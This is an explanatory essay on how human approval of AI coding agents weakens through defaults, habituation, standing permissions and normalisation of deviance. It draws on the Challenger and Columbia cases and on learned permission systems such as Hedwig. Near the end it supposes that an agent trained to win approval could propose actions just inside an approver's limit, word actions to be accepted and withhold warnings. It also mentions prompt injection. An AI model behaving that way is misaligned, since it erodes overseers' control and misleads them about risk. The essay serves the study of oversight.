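A default is an option that applies unless someone chooses another. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when donating was the default, and 42% when not donating was the default. White (2021) also reports, in *The Limits of Defaults*, that 79% agreed when they had to choose with nothing preselected. Compared with that group, agreement was only 3 points higher when donating was the default but 37 points lower when not donating was, so the default mattered most when it went against what people would otherwise have chosen.

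A permission prompt might similarly highlight "approve", so that pressing Enter accepts the action. If developers would accept 93% of prompts anyway, the highlighting can add at most 7 percentage points to the approval rate. But those 7 points matter a great deal, because a careful developer's refusals include most of the dangerous commands.

Researchers have proposed three reasons why defaults work. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, or use it as a reference point, so that giving up what it offers feels like a loss. A developer might press Enter to accept an agent's command because it is quick, because the highlighting suggests that such commands are usually safe, or because refusing feels like giving up progress. Saving effort requires no judgement of risk, and an implied recommendation changes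 what the developer believes about the danger. Only the reference point would change how they weigh harm against benefit.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no decisions, people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to choose an option when it was the default than when they had to opt in. The overall effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but it varied widely. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two.

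To compare the three explanations, two trained raters judged how strongly each was likely to apply in each study, given the study's design. Defaults worked better when they implied a recommendation or seemed to be the status quo, while effort made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about the result on effort, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. In real systems, that difficulty can vary a lot. Chile, for instance, replaced a tick-box for opting out of organ donation with a requirement for a notarised statement.

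Time pressure may matter too. In experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults in favour of an action had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A developer who wants to get back to work is more like the people who had to decide quickly.

Researchers disagree about the size of these effects. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 400 estimates of the effects of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations and moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this bias, the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the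 structure of a decision, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from 0 to 0.43.

But defaults may be an exception. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues reject the original average for nudges in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but they name defaults as one of the few kinds that might have such effects. They cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose tests suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Those tests are less reliable when results vary as much as these did.

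Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the corrected averages. About 91% of the published estimates were positive, so the true average could be near zero only if many negative results went unpublished. The correction methods infer these missing results partly by assuming true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If most nudges do almost nothing and a few work well, the same published results could arise with fewer missing studies. Either way, an average across studies of cafeteria portions and pension plans is a poor guide to how a highlighted button affects approvals. Measuring that would require showing developers the same commands with and without the highlighting.

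### Permissions that outlast the task

A highlighted button is a weak default because the agent still waits for an answer. A standing permission, a rule that allows a whole class of future actions, is a stronger default because those actions go ahead if the developer does nothing.

Suppose the developer of the online shop lets the agent run a Python script that fills the practice database with made-up orders, and chooses "always allow" for Python commands. Three weeks later, the agent runs the production migration as a Python script. No prompt appears, so the migration runs without the developer having judged it. They may not remember the rule, because it removes the prompts that would have reminded them of it.

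When a user switches Claude Code to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions, it drops standing rules that allow any shell command, any script in languages such as Python or Ruby, or any command run through a package manager. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run code formatters. Anthropic says that many users set up the broad rules for convenience while they were answering prompts manually, and that keeping them would let the most damaging commands bypass the reviewer. In effect, the company does not treat a broad rule as considered consent to everything the rule covers. It acknowledges that its list of rules to drop is incomplete.

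Permission to work in a certain place can also be too broad. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others. Some developers avoid standing permissions for reasons like this. In the survey, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

A blanket rule can make a strict approver look lenient. Suppose a rule covers 100 commands, 95 with a 0.5% chance of causing harm and five with a 20% chance, and the harm would be equally serious in each case. The average chance is about 1.5%. A developer with a cost ratio K of 19 accepts a chance of up to 5%, so they should allow the whole class if the only alternative is to refuse it all. The log will then contain five actions with a 20% chance of harm, which someone judging them individually would accept only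 with a K of 4 or less. The developer's K is still 19, but they applied it to the class as a whole.

### How fast attention falls

When prompts appear, people may stop looking at them carefully. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and fell further with later viewings.

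Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), studied habituation over a five-day working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 40 security warnings, each four times a day for three seconds, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed. For example, they might have a warning symbol or a red background, or jiggle or grow on the screen.

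| Average per warning | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) | 9.10 | 8.08 | 8.09 | 7.71 | 7.35 |
| Seconds spent looking | 2.35 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.08 |

Eye fixations on the warnings fell by 19% over the week, and more than half of that drop came between the first and second days. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 over the four showings. By the next morning people had regained about 0.37, around half of the day's loss, so they started each day a little less attentive than the last. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline by about a third within a day and a fifth across the week, but did not improve the overnight recovery.

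Someone who recognises a dangerous request can refuse it at a glance, so looking less at a warning doesn't necessarily mean ignoring it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to measure what people did. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each download, a prompt listed what the app would be able to do. Participants had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos.

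At the start, participants refused 87% of the apps that asked for one of these permissions. After three weeks, those whose prompts always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose prompts kept changing refused 76%. Participants saw fewer than five prompts a day on average, and a developer may get far more than that from a coding agent.

Lost attention is the most likely explanation for about 21 of the 32 points by which refusals fell in the group with unchanging prompts. Participants may have stopped believing in the danger because none of the apps caused harm, but this can't easily explain why one group refused so many more apps than the other, since the apps were equally harmless for both. The changing prompts might have looked more alarming, but then the groups should have differed from the start. The other 11 points could reflect further habituation, less fear of the apps or a looser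 risk standard.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who get used to harmless notifications pay less attention to security warnings, and this may happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, but a day of prompts about `npm test` could still make them less attentive to the first migration request. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that the effect is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or require a different kind of response.

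Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation, which reduces attention to a message, from habit, a learned action that a cue sets off automatically, such as pressing Enter when a prompt appears. A bright red prompt might catch the developer's attention, but they may already have pressed Enter. Changing the required action can help. In a 2007 experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, people ignored fewer warnings in risky situations when the option buttons appeared in random positions.

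### What an unread approval leaves unchanged

At the end of the app experiment, participants rated how concerned they were about each permission. Average concern was 6.03 out of 7 for the four forbidden permissions and 1.97 for the safe ones. People were still very concerned about permissions that many of them had been granting, which fits a lapse in attention better than a new tolerance for harm. However, Vance and colleagues measured concern only once, so it may have been higher at the start, and participants knew which answers the researchers would consider sensible.

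If the developer's risk standard is intact, they only need to start paying attention again. In the app experiment, people's odds of refusing a risky app roughly doubled after a break of at least a day, although the estimate was barely statistically significant. A developer who has been approving prompts by reflex may likewise refuse the production migration the next morning, once they read it. If their risk standard has loosened, though, they will keep approving such migrations however carefully they read.

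An approval log usually contains the same entry for both developers. But it can at least mark actions that went ahead under a standing rule, so that nobody mistakes them for individual decisions.

### When habit might become a standard

Habit could still change a risk standard indirectly. Suppose a colleague asks the developer why they approved the migration. The developer barely remembers the prompt but, instead of admitting this, says the risk was reasonable for a small shop. If they come to believe this explanation, they may apply it to the next migration, even though they read that one in full.

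The evidence for this sequence is thin and comes from other settings. In the experiments on choice blindness and false feedback, people defended answers they had never given or moved towards them, but the experimenters had just told them that those answers were theirs. A developer who approved a prompt without reading it may not remember it, and so may have nothing to justify. They can also admit that they weren't reading, as some of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' interviews did. Research on whether choosing changes preferences also helps little, because it mostly concerns deliberate choices between options that people have compared.

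A standing permission might change the standard more directly, by becoming the reference point. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a policy more attractive when researchers arbitrarily labelled it the status quo. After months in which Python scripts ran without a prompt, a developer may see that as normal and regard any new prompt as a restriction that needs a reason. They might then accept more risk even when paying full attention. This too is an extrapolation, since the experiment tested policies, not permissions. In the meta-analysis of defaults, those that seemed to be the status quo had larger effects, but the link was not statistically significant in one of the checks.

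## Normalisation of deviance

People can also come to accept more danger while paying full attention and writing down their reasons. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging the rubber seals in these joints, but its engineers examined the damage after each flight and judged that the shuttle could fly again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety rule because nothing bad followed.

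Something similar could happen to a developer who approves a production migration after many smaller database changes have gone well. The developer may have read every prompt and may believe that the earlier successes justify the migration.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

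The first warning came before any shuttle had flown. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which could stop the secondary ring from sealing. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged, but NASA kept it. Damage then appeared in flight:

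| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | Why the flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and began testing other ways to apply it |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test |
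| January 1985, after record cold | Gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | The damage seemed consistent with earlier flights, and engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | NASA blamed a leak test at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure |

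In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), Vaughan identifies the first acceptance of damage as the critical one. The engineers had expected no damage, found some and decided it was acceptable. That decision became a precedent, so they could compare new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

The remedy in the last row also made erosion more common. The leak test blew air through the joint, and at higher pressure the air left more holes in the putty for hot gas to pass through. Marshall had already raised the pressure for the joints between booster segments in early 1984. Those joints had shown damage on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the change. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted it because the stronger test gave them more confidence that the rings were in place.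 According to Vaughan, by mid-1985 engineers found regular erosion reassuring because they had predicted it and it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

After the April 1985 damage came to light, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. This formal restriction was meant to stay in place until someone had solved the problem or given good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

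On the evening before that flight, 34 people at three sites held a two-hour telephone conference about the cold forecast for the morning. Thiokol engineers recommended against launching, the first time engineers had done so this late before a flight. The joint that failed was at about 31°F at launch, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The participants compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The Presidential Commission later included the undamaged flights in the comparison. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

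Managers at NASA and Thiokol rejected the advice to wait. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. By then the people who wanted to stop had to prove their case, whereas years earlier any erosion would have counted against flying. After 50 successful database changes, an approver may feel a similar pressure to justify refusing the next one, but not approving it.

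### Formal review and broken rules

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every NASA rule for launch decisions, although many people concluded after the disaster that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with the damaged joints. The schedule did matter, because it left no time to test a problem that seemed tolerable on the existing data. But the engineers drew confidence from having followed the procedures, so the reviews helped to make the danger seem acceptable when they should have exposed it.

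Each level of review also received less information than the one below. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall listed low temperature as a factor in the damage. The version that reached NASA's top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy in *System Effects*. Senior officials knew about the erosion, but they relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. A manager who reads that a developer has approved 50 database changes without an incident depends on the developer's judgement in the same way.

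Some of the Presidential Commission's evidence is harder to reconcile with an account based on conformity. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission blamed managers who knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Formal review can normalise a danger without anyone breaking a rule, but at NASA some people did break reporting rules.

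It is also unclear whether NASA's risk standard changed. Vaughan writes that the engineers accepted more and more risk, but also that they thought the shuttle was safe because the secondary ring would hold, so they may have changed only their estimate of the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette and summed up NASA's reasoning as "We can lower our standards a little bit". But in his description, people lowered their standards because an uneventful flight had convinced them that the risk was smaller.

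The engineers' reactions in 1985 are mixed evidence on whether their risk standards had changed. When Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol learned that a primary ring had failed to seal, he warned his management in writing that a similar failure elsewhere could kill people, and he asked for a team to work on the problem immediately. Years of accepting erosion had not made him willing to accept a danger he recognised. But Vaughan reports that engineers with growing concerns, including those who later opposed the launch, kept recommending flights in the official reviews. They may have hoped to fix the joint in time, felt they needed more data to support their doubts, or come to tolerate a larger chance of disaster.

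### Columbia and the problem of hindsight

In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing's heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted eroded seals. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but after the first one engineers decided that the shuttle could withstand the damage, and later strikes then seemed normal. The Board compared NASA's record of past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design.

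NASA had a reassuring label, "in-family", for problems that resembled earlier ones, and gave them less attention. In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck a booster. Managers set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images to check it for damage, and managers refused (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*).

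Vaughan joined the Board's research staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the Board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent confirmation. Investigators of both accidents also knew the outcome, which makes every earlier acceptance of risk look like a step towards disaster. The Board raised this objection to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because players know they might die, while NASA's staff thought they had good reasons to expect a safe flight.

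Organisations accept many departures from their original rules that don't lead to disaster, and commissions don't investigate those cases, so two accidents can't show how often such decisions turn out badly. Some of these decisions simply reflect what the organisation has learned, because a first safety limit is often a guess that experience can correct in either direction.

The Board notes that NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and other defects that clearly threatened the shuttle. If its staff had become more willing to risk losing a shuttle, they should have been more willing to fly with these defects too. This again suggests that they had misjudged particular dangers.

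One mistake in the Challenger case could be seen at the time. Thiokol had calculated that O-ring erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but it reached 0.171. NASA explained that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed. But NASA had relied on that calculation to keep flying, so it should have reconsidered that decision when the calculation failed, even though the shuttle had returned safely. Similarly, a developer may approve migrations because the agent always makes a backup first. If the agent once skips the backup, that reason no longer holds, even if no data is lost.

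### What a clean record can show

NASA had launched the shuttle 24 times without losing one before the Challenger disaster. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been about 38%.

The same arithmetic applies to approvals. If each approved action has a probability h of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n approvals is (1 − h)ⁿ. After 300 approvals without harm, the 95% upper bound on h is about 1%, because at that rate 300 harmless approvals in a row would occur only 5% of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of approvals approximates this bound.) The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 harmless approvals are not enough to establish that. With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, 300 approvals pass without harm about 74% of the time.

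Suppose 100 developers each approve 300 actions at that rate. On average, 74 of them will see no harm, and each of those 74 might reasonably feel, based on an accurate record, that the agent has earned more freedom. The other 26 will experience all of the harmful actions, about 30 in total.

A clean record must also be longer when more is at stake. The first section's approver, with a cost ratio K of 19, accepts a chance of harm of up to 5%, and about 59 clean approvals put the upper bound on that chance below 5%. For production migrations, the same approver should use a K of 190, which lowers the limit to about 0.5% and raises the number of clean migrations needed to about 570. At one a month, that would take more than 47 years. The developer will have to judge the migration by reading it or testing it on a copy, because the agent won't have a long enough record of migrations.

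Even a long record helps only if it covers similar conditions, and Challenger's launch was 22 degrees colder than any before it.

People who learn about a risk from experience often behave as if rare harms were even rarer than they are. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who were not told the odds and learned by pressing buttons that produced sample outcomes.

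Many of these students had probably never seen the large loss. They typically drew about 15 samples across the two options, and someone who draws seven times from the risky one has a 48% chance of missing a 10% event. In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that such small samples explain most of the difference. If so, the students who learned by sampling had seen too little to know the odds, and were no more tolerant of losses than the others. A developer with a short, clean record may be misjudging the odds of a large loss for the same reason.

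Even when something goes wrong, people may not count it as a warning. Suppose the agent's migration deletes the wrong table, but a colleague happens to have copied it that morning. The developer could conclude that migrations are dangerous, or that the shop copes well with mistakes. In a 2008 study of such near misses by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, participants rated the manager of a space project about as highly when the mission had escaped failure by luck as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when it had failed.

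In another task, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that it had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on, although everyone was given the same odds of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses can make the same probability feel less dangerous. Of the research on clean records, this comes closest to showing a changed risk standard, because participants accepted more risk at the same stated odds. But some of them may have inferred from the rover's survival that it was tougher than those odds implied.

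### Do small steps make people more lenient?

Challenger's history also suggests that people accept a large departure more readily if it happens in small steps. The experiment that seemed to test this most directly has not held up. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people approved or rejected estimates of the money in pictured jars, each holding about $10. For half of them, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to $14, while for the rest they stayed at $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group reportedly approved 52% of them and the other group 24%.

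In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report where their data came from. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025), a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, which she denies. The 2009 paper was not among them, but its figures are no longer good evidence for a slippery slope.

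Even a successful replication would not have shown whether participants' risk standards had changed. In the paper's second study, participants who had seen the gradual rise later estimated the jars at $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. They apparently believed the jars held more money, which could explain the extra approvals without any greater tolerance for cheating. Approving an estimate they knew to be false also roughly broke even, since it earned 56 cents but carried a 10% chance of a $5 penalty.

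Research on people's own dishonesty has produced conflicting results. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports four studies in which people cheated more after gradually increasing temptations. In the six experiments of *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025), gradual change also made people more likely to begin cheating continuously. But Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*.

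In the bribery game, as PsyPost describes it, some players could take an official on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in all later rounds of bidding. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and offer the holiday later. Both routes cost the same, but players were much more likely to bribe when they could do it in one step. Perhaps a single serious offence is easier to excuse than a series of smaller ones.

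These participants were deciding whether to cheat for their own benefit, while an approver judges someone else's proposals. In the colour experiments by Levari and colleagues, participants judged what others presented, and gradual and sudden changes had nearly the same effect. So there is little reason to assume that an approver would catch a sudden jump in risk but miss a gradual one.

Older research on requests offers some evidence that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned Californian housewives and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the products they used. Of those who heard just this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect,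 and a common explanation is that people who have agreed once start to see themselves as helpful.

The effect is less dependable than this experiment suggests. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the later studies and found a small effect overall, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the reverse. Starting with a large request can also work. In a 1975 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people were more likely to agree to a modest request after refusing a very large one. An agent that asks for full access, is refused and then asks for one folder might do as well as one that starts small. These studies also measured whether people would do a favour. The housewives who let the men in may have felt more obliged to help without thinking a stranger's visit any more acceptable.

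### When software proposes the next step

Since 2025, some people who work on AI security have applied Vaughan's term to AI systems. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recommends Johann Rehberger's essay of the same name and connects it with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about this weakness until an attack causes headline-grabbing economic damage.

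A clean record is especially weak evidence that an agent is safe from attackers. Unlike a faulty O-ring, attackers can choose when to strike, and they may wait until enough agents handle money or customer data. A year without an attack might mean that the agent is secure, or only that nobody has yet found it worth attacking.

The term fits some approvals better than others. NASA's engineers noticed the damage, discussed it and decided it was acceptable. A team does something similar if it has a rule against letting agents change the production database, makes one exception that goes well, and cites that exception when the next request arrives. A developer who approves a migration without reading it has not judged any departure acceptable, so "habituation" describes that case better.

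Agents also differ from rocket joints because companies can train them on people's responses. Hot gas eroded the seals in the same way whatever the reviewers decided. If a company rewards an agent for finishing tasks and getting its proposals approved, the agent may learn, without any plan to weaken approvers' standards, to ask for as much as they will accept or to describe actions in the terms they accept most readily.

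Suppose an approver accepts any action up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one that has already gone well. If the agent's proposals vary at random, few will fall just inside that limit, so the limit will rise slowly. But an agent that has learned the limit could propose an action just inside it every time. After 24 such steps, the number of successful shuttle launches before the Challenger disaster, the approver would be accepting almost ten times the original risk. No known study has measured whether agents behave like this with permission prompts.

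Thiokol wanted to keep its NASA contract, so it had an interest in approval. But its engineers understood the joint better than most people at NASA, and some of them argued against the launch. An agent trained to win approval might not give such a warning, even if it had information that would worry the approver.

Evidence about agents can accumulate faster than evidence about the shuttle, which took almost five years to complete 24 flights. A developer who approves 100 actions a day has an even chance of seeing a 1 in 1,000 harm within about seven working days, if the damage is visible. Experience can therefore correct a mistaken belief about routine file edits fairly soon. Production migrations are much rarer, and the company behind the agent may replace the underlying model several times before the developer has approved a few dozen of them.

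## How systems learn oversight policies from approvals

A developer who has approved 50 edits to the shop's test files will probably approve the next one too, so a system could reasonably make it without asking. A learned oversight policy uses past approvals and rejections to work out which future actions need a person's consent, whereas a standing permission applies only if the developer sets it up. Whoever builds a learned policy has to decide what an approval is evidence of, because the developer may have weighed the risk, trusted the agent or not read the prompt.

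### How Hedwig decides when to ask

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a prototype coding agent that asks for permission less often as approvals accumulate. When the agent proposes to read or change a file, Hedwig first checks the developer's absolute rules, called hard constraints. If none of them settles the matter, a logistic regression classifier gives the action a score between 0 and 1:

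score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₃x₁₃

The x's are 13 features of the action, and the b's are weights that say how much each one counts. The features include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, how confident the AI model is, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The weights start from values fitted to synthetic decisions, because a new project has no history. After each real decision, Hedwig adjusts them slightly, so that similar actions score higher after an approval and lower after a denial. The score then determines what happens:

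| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The action runs and appears only in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The action runs, with a line for the developer to inspect afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Hedwig stops and asks |

Each approval affects later scores in two ways, by changing the weights and by adding to the count of earlier approvals. In one of the paper's examples, five approvals of changes to a utility file make further changes to that file more likely to run without a question in later sessions. With invented numbers, if a change starts with a z of −3.5 and each earlier approval adds 0.5, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.18 after four approvals, and Hedwig still asks. The fifth approval raises the score to 0.27, and the next such change runs without a question.

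Shukla and colleagues describe a history like this as evidence that similar actions were "safe and acceptable" in that part of the project. But an approval comes before the outcome, so it can show at most that the developer found the action acceptable at the time.

The threshold of 0.20 is also low. Because the classifier learns from approvals and denials, a score of 0.25 means a predicted 75% chance that the developer would reject the action, yet the action runs. Let I be the burden of a question on the developer, and C the harm from running an action they would have rejected. Running the action unasked does less expected harm than asking only if (1 − score) × C is less than I. At a score of 0.20, C must be less than 1.25 times I, so an unwanted action would have to be hardly worse than an interruption. An unnecessary question takes the developer about two seconds, according to the paper.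 An unwanted code edit may do little more harm than that, but a bad production migration does far more, and Hedwig does not yet consider whether a change is reversible.

Hard constraints offer some protection because approvals don't weaken them. A developer can write "never write to files under config/prod/", confirm Hedwig's interpretation of the rule, and rely on software outside the AI model to enforce it, but the developer has to foresee the need for the rule. Developers can also revoke a learned preference, such as trust in changes to the API (the part of a program that other programs use). Hedwig then asks about every API change again, whatever they approved before. But they must first notice that they have become too lenient, which may be difficult if their risk standard has moved.

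### A test with invented developers

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two programming tasks that required 11 file changes. They invented a cautious developer, who rejected every change to the API, data model or settings, and a permissive one, who approved 19 of 20 proposals. Hedwig trained on 20 decisions from each, repeated three times. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which of the 11 changes each developer would want to review. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with the developers' preferences given as written instructions, and once with no instructions.

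| | Questions to the cautious developer | Needed questions asked (out of 4) | Questions to the permissive developer (none needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written preferences | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code without them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes that it had been instructed to raise. Hedwig asked about everything the cautious developer needed to see, but it also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily, partly because it is designed to always ask about some API changes and about files it has not read before.

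Each system ran only once per developer, and Hedwig had a training history while Claude Code started without one. The count also leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The test does show that different histories can lead Hedwig to ask different numbers of questions. But the invented developers had fixed preferences and never got tired, so it can't show what Hedwig would learn from a person whose attention or risk standard changed. The tasks were also routine, and according to the paper, Hedwig might behave differently on data migrations.

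The learned weights are hard to interpret as attitudes to risk. In a separate exercise with 15 synthetic decisions per developer, the weight on risky types of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one, the opposite of what their behaviour would suggest. The weights on other features, such as the number of earlier denials, may have captured the difference between the developers instead.

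### What unread approvals teach a classifier

Hedwig also uses the overall approval rate. If at least 90% of past decisions were approvals, it asks fewer questions and stops pausing for developers to approve low-risk plans. Typical users of Claude Code, who accept 93% to 97% of prompts, would exceed that threshold.

The 90% rule would give the same extra freedom to all three developers in the first section, whose approval rates rose to 90% for different reasons, even though they let through between 8 and 29 harmful actions per 1,000 proposals. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold suits drifting preferences poorly. They suggest giving recent decisions more weight, but that would make the policy follow a loosened standard more quickly.

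Unread approvals can mislead the classifier even more than the 90% rule. Suppose a developer approves a share f of prompts without reading them and judges the rest. If they would accept a particular proposal with probability a after reading it, their overall chance of approving it is

f + (1 − f) × a

This can't be lower than f. A developer who approves half of all prompts unread will approve half of the proposals they would always reject if they read them. A classifier that learned this pattern perfectly would never give a score below 0.5, so Hedwig's learned policy would never trigger a request for approval. The same is true for any developer who approves more than a fifth of prompts unread. Only the hard constraints and Hedwig's other fixed checks would still apply.

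The calculation assumes that the developer skips prompts at random. A developer who skips only `npm test` and reads every request about the production database would teach the classifier a useful distinction. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and a classifier that learned accurately from their answers would score such commands at about 0.86. Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes and counts deliberate approvals separately. Giving the other approvals less weight could reduce the problem.

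### Predicting what users will allow

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used decisions from real people, although these concerned personal data rather than commands. The researchers asked 205 participants to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide, for example, whether it could give their passport details to a travel-booking tool. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that occasion only.

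The system predicts these answers in two steps. It first uses collaborative filtering, a method common in shopping recommendations, to find users with similar past choices and predict the person's answers from what those users allowed. A language model then receives the highest-confidence predictions, along with the person's own earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. It predicts whether the person would allow the request and gives a confidence level.

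| Information about the user's past decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 earlier tasks | 77.7% |
| Decisions from 4 to 16 earlier tasks | 85.1% |
| The same, counting only high-confidence predictions | 94.4% |

The high-confidence predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, so users would still have had to decide the other three quarters. Users granted permission in about 69% of the decisions in the data, so a system that allowed every request would have been right slightly more often than the predictor without history. With the full history, the predictor still allowed about 15% of the requests that users had refused.

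Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers. They treated these answers as preferences the assistant could apply to later requests, and excluded cases where users wanted to be asked again. Those may be the cases where people are least sure what they will accept.

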